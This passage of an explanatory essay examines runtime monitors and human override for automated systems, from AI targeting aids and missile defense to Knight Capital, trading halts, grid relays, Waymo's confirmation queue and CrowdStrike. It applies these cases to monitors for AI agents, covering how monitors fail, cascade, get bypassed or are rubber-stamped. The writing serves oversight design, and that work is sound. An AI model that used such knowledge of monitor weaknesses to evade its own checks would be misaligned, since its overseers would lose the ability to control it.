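Even for missile defense, the argument omits how people react after a weapon kills their own side. The F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that threatened him, and batteries kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. Commanders had no way to stop only the wrong launches, so they used standby, which also delayed correct ones. A weapon that nobody can stop may protect less, because its own side stops using it.

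A further objection is legal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander who cannot stop a weapon cannot meet this duty after launch. Most countries have ratified the protocol, but the United States has not.

The rest of the argument is a good reason to choose defaults carefully. If the monitor on a missile defense system loses its own data during an attack, it should normally stop interfering and tell the crew, much as Auto GCAS stays inactive when its data fail. A drone looking for moving targets in a town should break off if its monitor loses its data. A missile defense battery should also hold fire in that case when no attack is under way, so its crew needs a clear procedure for changing the default when an attack begins.

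### Targeting advice

Software that recommends targets does not fire anything, so a monitor can only delay, flag or withhold its advice. The Department of Defense's test guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. CSIS wants Directive 3000.09 to treat targeting software as a weapon system when it can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. That change would still not cover a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report.

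Such a chatbot nearly caused an international incident this year. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which relies on four unnamed sources. During the war with Iran, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

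Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the error. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination.

The report looked like an ordinary intelligence product and left out the main warning sign, which was that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A simple monitor could have held the report until it included that fact and a link to the manifest. The Navy could still have reached the ship after an hour's check, because a ship travelling at 15 knots covers only 28 kilometres in that time. This approach is much harder to apply to a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in 10 minutes, and a monitor for that kind of target might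 have to flag the problem without holding the recommendation.

This near miss is also evidence for human review, because officials who went back to the source material caught the problem. People who read only the finished report had passed it on.

No one stopped the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war in February. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, puts the deaths at more than 150, most of them children, and attributes the strike to what was probably outdated data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that systems had not shared information with each other. It is still uncertain how much AI contributed. The military used Maven, an AI-enabled command system built by Palantir, to coordinate about 1,000 strikes that day, but outdated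 records and missed notes caused mistaken strikes long before AI.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This will help if the system can read the newer information. If the analyst's note is in a separate database, Maven will review the same old record and reach the same answer.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on these questions, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, so the hearing gave a fuller account of the dangers than of the military's needs.

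In May, Stanley (2026) made the Pentagon's case to the House Armed Services Committee, saying that Maven's engineers worked alongside soldiers to build tools that strengthen human judgment, and that the system had shortened the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East. Faster targeting can endanger people, but it can also protect them, for instance when a strike destroys a launcher before it fires.

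Whether people can keep up with the pace of strikes depends partly on how many reviewers there are. In a sworn statement quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the military had used Maven, with help from xAI's chatbot Grok, to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is an average of one target every three minutes, but each review can take longer because different people can review different targets at once. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, 2,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, which 11 reviewers on duty at all times could finish in the 96 hours. Reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets within 24 hours would take about 21 reviewers. Planners can also review fixed targets before a war begins. These estimates leave out training and shift changes, but the tempo of a campaign does not seem to make careful review impossible by itself.

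Adding reviewers will not help if they approve everything. Keating cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants, even though the system was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputes that account and says analysts verify targets independently. People who review hundreds of recommendations face the same pressure to approve without checking as users of coding agents.

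A monitor should therefore flag a few specific problems that a reviewer can check, such as a building whose latest image is several years old. If 10% of the first day's 1,000 targets were flagged, reviewing them for 30 minutes each would take 50 hours, or about two people working around the clock. If the monitor flagged half of all targets, reviewers would probably soon stop reading the flags. Commanders should also track how often reviewers reject flagged targets, since a rate near zero may mean that the flags are wrong or that nobody is checking them.

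### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its annual defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what they would require:

- human supervision, with a way to intervene or end an operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
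- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The text, which largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, also prohibits AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, and the rest of the committee's bill encourages the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous systems.

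The case for a statute is that a directive offers little security. ARI (2026) pointed out to the committees that the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote, and that the directive's key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is undefined. ARI wants an operator to approve each target with enough time and information to exercise real judgment. The case for leaving the matter to the Pentagon is that the technology changes faster than Congress legislates, and that a fixed rule may suit one use and fail in another. For example, manual control is a good fallback for a drone with a working link but a poor one for a battery facing five missiles at once.

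The proposed store of incidents could be the most useful provision, because it would collect the near misses that show how often demands occur. It would be more useful if it also included false trips and bypasses, which the listed requirements don't mention. Testing is another weak point, because the committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

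A bipartisan House bill is more specific about targeting advice. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would require human oversight or approval of lethal force and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. For the Chinese ship, commanders would have had to read the manifest. At Minab the check might have failed, because an old database entry is also a non-AI source. The second source needs to be independent and recent, and requiring only that it not be produced by AI would not ensure either.

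### Suppliers' limits on military use

The companies that supply AI models may also want the power to stop or restrict them. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight* describes the same dispute as a company objecting to the removal of its safeguards. Describing a refusal suggests that the company was trying to control the military, while describing an objection suggests that it was defending existing terms, so each wording favours one side.

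The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, degrade it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Of the five powers, the supplier therefore loses the power to trip the system or change its thresholds on its own. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

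The government has good reasons for not wanting a supplier to be able to cut off a model during an operation. The supplier cannot know who is depending on the model at that moment, and an enemy who broke into the supplier's computers could cut it off too. Elected officials and the military chain of command, not a company's executives, answer for the use of force. CSIS goes further and argues that the government should own the software that coordinates its weapons, so that no chief executive's decision can interrupt it.

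The company also has a strong argument. A developer may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and it has a legitimate interest in refusing work for which it thinks the model is unfit. If the government can remove every safeguard, the developer's knowledge has no effect once the contract is signed. ARI's warning about unpredictable behaviour applies here, because the supplier's engineers may be the people best placed to find a dangerous fault after delivery. The disagreement over surveillance is different because even a perfectly reliable model could serve a purpose that the company rejects, and a runtime monitor cannot resolve a dispute about purpose.

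A remote switch can leave people exposed in the middle of an operation. A restriction that both sides agree on before deployment avoids that danger and gives the military time to choose another supplier. The government's argument is therefore much stronger against the switch than against a company that declines a use in advance. The supplier's best argument is that it knows the system's faults, which supports requiring it to report them at once to an officer who can order the stop, with a fallback ready.

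The memorandum calls for models from several suppliers, which would make such a fallback easier to provide. But the military would have to retest its monitors with the replacement model before relying on that model. If those tests take three months, a supplier that wants to withdraw should give at least three months' notice, and the military should have a second model already tested for any use that cannot wait that long.

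## Markets, power grids, roads and computer networks

Stock markets, power grids, robotaxi fleets and computer networks also act faster than people can follow. Unlike a single drone or missile battery, each contains many monitors. When one monitor trips, it can set off others, and if many trip together, they can overwhelm the people who have to respond.

| | What trips | How fast | At whose command | Main cost |
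|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | A broker's check on orders, or an exchange's halt | Milliseconds for a check, seconds for a halt | The broker's or exchange's software | Investors cannot trade, and related prices become unreliable |
| Power grids | A relay that disconnects a line or generator | Usually under a tenth of a second | The relay alone | The rest of the grid has to absorb the change |
| Robotaxis | The car stops and asks for confirmation | At once, though the answer may take minutes | The car's software, until a remote assistant answers | A blocked road |
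| Computer networks | Security software isolates a computer | Seconds | The software, under rules from its supplier and customer | Everything that depends on that computer stops |

### Knight Capital and checks before a trade

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, started using new software to send orders to exchanges. A technician had not copied it to one of the firm's eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders because it could not tell when they had been filled. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had traded 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

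Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. But nobody had designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that it was not connected to order entry and so could not stop orders when the firm passed its capital limits. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the fault, and they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

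Suppose the unwanted positions grew steadily to $4.5 billion over the 45 minutes, or $100 million a minute. An automatic limit of $50 million would have stopped the trading after 30 seconds. If a person had needed five minutes to notice the problem and stop it, the positions would have reached $500 million.

A U.S. rule adopted in 2010, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control the checks itself, so a customer cannot switch them off. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel.

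A limit on the total matters because many ordinary-looking orders can each pass an individual check and still cause harm together. AI agents need a combined limit for the same reason. If a company lets each of 200 purchasing agents spend $5,000 a day, one shared fault could cost it $1 million in a day without any agent exceeding its own limit. A combined limit is harder to set for harms such as deleted files and leaked records, which have no common unit.

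### Trading halts that lead to more halts

Stock exchanges have monitors too. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes one called limit up-limit down, approved in May 2012, which prevents trades in a stock at prices far from its recent ones. If the price stays at the edge of the permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes so that people can check whether the price makes sense.

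On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 of these halts. More than 80% involved exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Most of these products are funds that trade like a stock, and traders value them by adding up the prices of the stocks they hold. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that nearly half of those stocks did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of separate safeguards against a crash. Without prices for those stocks, the funds' own prices fell rapidly and set off the halts.

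Both safeguards worked as designed, but one removed information that traders needed to keep prices within the other's limits. This cannot fully explain what happened, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks, which do not depend on the New York opening, also swung wildly. Compliance Week (2016) reports that exchanges made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways, and that they later agreed to harmonise their halts.

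China's experience shows how people can change their behaviour when a circuit breaker is about to trip. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused the country's stock markets for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed them for the day. On 4 January the index fell 5%, trading paused, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the index hit both limits within half an hour of the opening. The regulator withdrew the circuit breaker that night, after four trading days.

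Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did, and a further fall of only two percentage points after the pause would close it. The American equivalent pauses trading at falls of 7% and 13% and closes the market at 20%. It paused trading on four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach the 13% limit on any of them. The comparison is only suggestive, because Chinese investors were also worried about the currency and the economy, and the index fell another 5% on 11 January with no circuit breaker in place.

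Pausing one AI agent can also mislead others that depend on it. Suppose a monitor pauses the agent that reports a shop's stock levels. A pricing agent might take the missing reports to mean that the shelves are empty and raise prices until its own monitor trips. The paused agent's monitor should therefore send the other agents a message that the data has stopped. A company's agents seem less likely than traders in a market to rush to act before a monitor trips, because traders gain by selling before their rivals, while a company's agents have no such incentive unless someone gives them one.

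### Protective relays

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line, transformer or generator. When the readings indicate a fault, such as a tree touching a line, the relay opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment. It does this without human approval because a fault can do serious damage before a person could read an alarm.

Relay engineers call a relay dependable if it has few missed demands and secure if it has few false trips. (This kind of security has nothing to do with attackers.) Engineers have traditionally favoured dependability, since a healthy grid can lose one line to a false trip without cutting anyone off. But a false trip does much more harm when the grid is already under strain.

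North American grid companies report every "misoperation", which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines as a failure to operate, a late operation or an unnecessary one. The *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) from NERC, which sets the continent's grid standards, counts 1,085 misoperations for 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. In the western region, the rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). Only six of the 53 misoperations there were failures or delays during a fault, but WECC considers these more severe because the fault lasts longer and more distant relays have to clear it. *NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also found that unnecessary trips are by far the most common kind of misoperation.

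A misoperation rate depends partly on how many real faults occur, so it does not show how often a relay trips falsely over time. ReliabilityFirst's rates rise in the first and last quarters of the year, when relays operate less often. In the region that covers the northeastern United States and eastern Canada, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. About a third of that increase came from a fall in the number of operations, and the rest from a rise in misoperations. The same base-rate effect appeared in the earlier example of a busy software agent, where only 8% of trips were correct. Roughly 19 in 20 relay operations are correct, partly because a short circuit usually looks very different from normal current, whereas a harmful command may look just like a harmless one.

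Misoperations are rare but often appear in serious events. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that companies reported in 2024. This may be partly because a misoperation can turn a minor fault into an event large enough to report. ReliabilityFirst warns that staff under pressure to restore power often re-energise equipment without a thorough diagnosis, and the relay then misoperates again.

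### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the last seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
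| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The problem was high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When a relay disconnected a generator to protect it from high voltage, the grid lost that absorption, so the voltage rose further and relays disconnected more generators.

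Some of these trips were false under the grid's rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that some plants had set their relays to trip below the required voltage, while others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. At least ten trips broke the requirements, according to Digital Substation. Others are harder to classify. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A relay could therefore trip correctly at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. In its first report, in October 2025, the panel could not explain the two trips in Badajoz, according to Modern Power Systems.

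Better relay settings alone might not have prevented the blackout. The panel found no single cause, and its simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Operators had some of that capacity in shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but about 42% of the reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Connecting a reactor required a manual decision and processing time, and only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism. The last automatic defence, which disconnects customers, worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation and does not lower the voltage.

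The threshold rule helps explain why relays that protect each generator can endanger the grid. A generator's owner counts the damage avoided as B and the lost sales as C. This leaves out the effect on other generators, which can be by far the largest harm when voltage is high everywhere. Grid rules correct this by requiring generators to stay connected through moderate disturbances. The panel also wants operators to investigate unexpected generator trips on ordinary days, to find bad settings before they combine in a crisis.

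Large electricity users can cause a similar problem. Data centres protect their computers by switching to their own power when the voltage dips, and many may respond to the same dip. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest review, reports that data centres twice cut more than 1,000 MW of demand in 2025.

Monitors for AI agents could interact in the same way. Suppose 20 companies' agents use one payment service. If the service slows down, each company's monitor pauses its agents, and when the pauses end, all the agents retry and slow the service again. Restarting each agent after a different delay would spread the load. The comparison with a power grid only partly holds, though, because agents usually affect each other more slowly than generators, which voltage connects within a fraction of a second. The payment service can also refuse or queue requests, which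 a grid cannot do with a rise in voltage.

### Waymo's confirmation queue

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars stopped at intersections while they waited for a response.

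In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Lights were out from noon, but requests did not surge until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

When hundreds of driverless cars each wait a few minutes, they can block a city in an emergency. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). City staff could not reach anyone who could override the cars. They called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March.

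Such a queue can work for hours and then fail if cars begin to ask for help faster than the assistants can answer. If 20 assistants serve 800 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can answer 40 requests a minute, or one per car every 20 minutes. If every car asks for help after 10 minutes of driving, each then waits almost 10 minutes for an assistant.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
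|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |
| 20 minutes | Under a minute | Fewer than 40 |
| 10 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 380 |
| 5 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 580 |

Doubling the normal number of requests has little effect, but doubling it again leaves nearly half the fleet stopped. The numbers of cars and assistants are illustrative. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants in total, but declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars.

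More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, in some cases after an assistant answered its request. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was much smaller, and a threshold that suited a few cars produced too many requests when hundreds used it. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, called the episode a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Waymo took an hour to suspend its service, which supports that view.

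Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so they no longer need to ask a human at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes most of the queue of requests, but also a human check in unusual conditions. The 7,000 crossings are too few to rule out a rate of one serious error in 2,300, even if none of them involved one.

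The change also covers only one cause of mass stoppages. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that Waymo cars became stuck in traffic lanes after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026. The head of the firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line stops, "the rest turn into paperweights". After the power cut, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, had pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

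A company whose AI agents ask people for approval could meet the same problem. If a shared database fails, hundreds of agents may ask what to do within a minute, just when the engineers are repairing it. One answer could cover every agent with the same question, but a wrong answer would also reach all of them. The designer should also decide what an agent does if no answer comes. Just as a waiting car should pull out of traffic if it can, a waiting agent should undo its unfinished transaction so that it does not lock records that others need. Unlike cars in traffic, many software agents can wait for hours without blocking anyone.

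### Isolating computers on a network

Security software on a company's computers looks for signs of an intruder and can isolate a computer, leaving it connected only to the security team. It often has to act without approval, because an intruder may move from one computer to others within minutes.

The right threshold depends on the computer. If isolating an employee's laptop costs $200 in lost work and prevents $100,000 of harm when the intrusion is real, the software should act once the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.2%. Isolating a hospital's prescription server might cost $250,000 if done by mistake and prevent $500,000 of harm if the intrusion is real. The threshold would then be 33%, and it would be worth having a person on call to check cases below it.

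Designers also have to choose what happens when the monitor stops working. A firewall that fails open lets all traffic through, while one that fails closed blocks everything. By crashing the firewall, an attacker can get into the network if it fails open or shut down the business if it fails closed. A firewall protecting a payroll database can usually fail closed overnight, but one on a line that carries emergency calls should usually fail open. An AI agent's monitor can combine the two approaches by putting the agent in read-only mode when the classifier that checks its actions is unavailable.

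### The CrowdStrike update

A monitor can also crash the machine it protects. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection data to its Falcon software on Windows computers. The data caused Falcon to look for a 21st value in a list of only 20, so Falcon read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Falcon runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole computer. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

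Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. They included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that could no longer start. Someone usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file. At 15 minutes per computer, repairing all 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours.

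Spare servers did not help if they also ran Falcon, which made this a common-cause failure. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon but not updates to its detection data. CrowdStrike now releases such data in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive it. If the faulty update had gone to only 1% of the affected computers in the first two hours, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them. However, the other 99% would wait two hours longer for protection against a new attack.

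Suppliers of AI monitors face the same choice when they update a classifier that thousands of customers share. A bad update would probably be easier to repair than CrowdStrike's, because many of these classifiers run on the supplier's own computers, where the supplier can restore the old version without visiting each customer's machines. But a bad update there can also reach every customer within seconds unless the supplier releases it in stages.

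### When a whole fleet trips

Tests of a single agent cannot show how a fleet will fail. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with one false trip a year. If the trips are independent, the company has about three a day, and more than ten in a day roughly once in 20 years. If instead 10% of each agent's false trips have causes that trip the whole fleet, each agent still averages one a year, but all 1,000 stop together once a decade. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check and reset each agent, restarting the fleet takes 250 hours of work.

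The company can prepare by deciding which agents to restart first and by giving some of them a different monitor. A mixed fleet costs more to test, and its agents may treat similar requests differently, but if one monitor had a fault, the agents using another would keep working.

Another option is to cap the number of automatic trips. A network's security software might isolate at most 50 computers in ten minutes and then ask a person. If a bad update made the software mistake a common program for an attack, the cap would keep thousands of computers from being isolated. But if a real attack spread to 500 computers in ten minutes, the software could isolate only 50 of them before it had to ask.

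A sudden wave of trips could therefore mean that the monitor has failed or that something has gone wrong with every agent at once, such as a faulty model update. Ignoring the monitor is dangerous if the agents are at fault, but halting them all is expensive if the alarm is false. Until someone finds the cause, the company could hold only irreversible actions and let the agents continue with the rest. If agents with a different monitor run the same model on the same tasks and have not tripped, the original monitor is more likely to be at fault, though the other monitor might have missed a real problem.

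Monitors are easier to coordinate in a company that runs its own fleet than in a power grid or a stock market, where hundreds of owners choose their own settings. The company can roll out updates in stages, compare its monitors and stop every agent with one instruction. When thousands of companies use agents from the same supplier and their monitors halt those agents, only the supplier may be able to see that the halts have a common cause.
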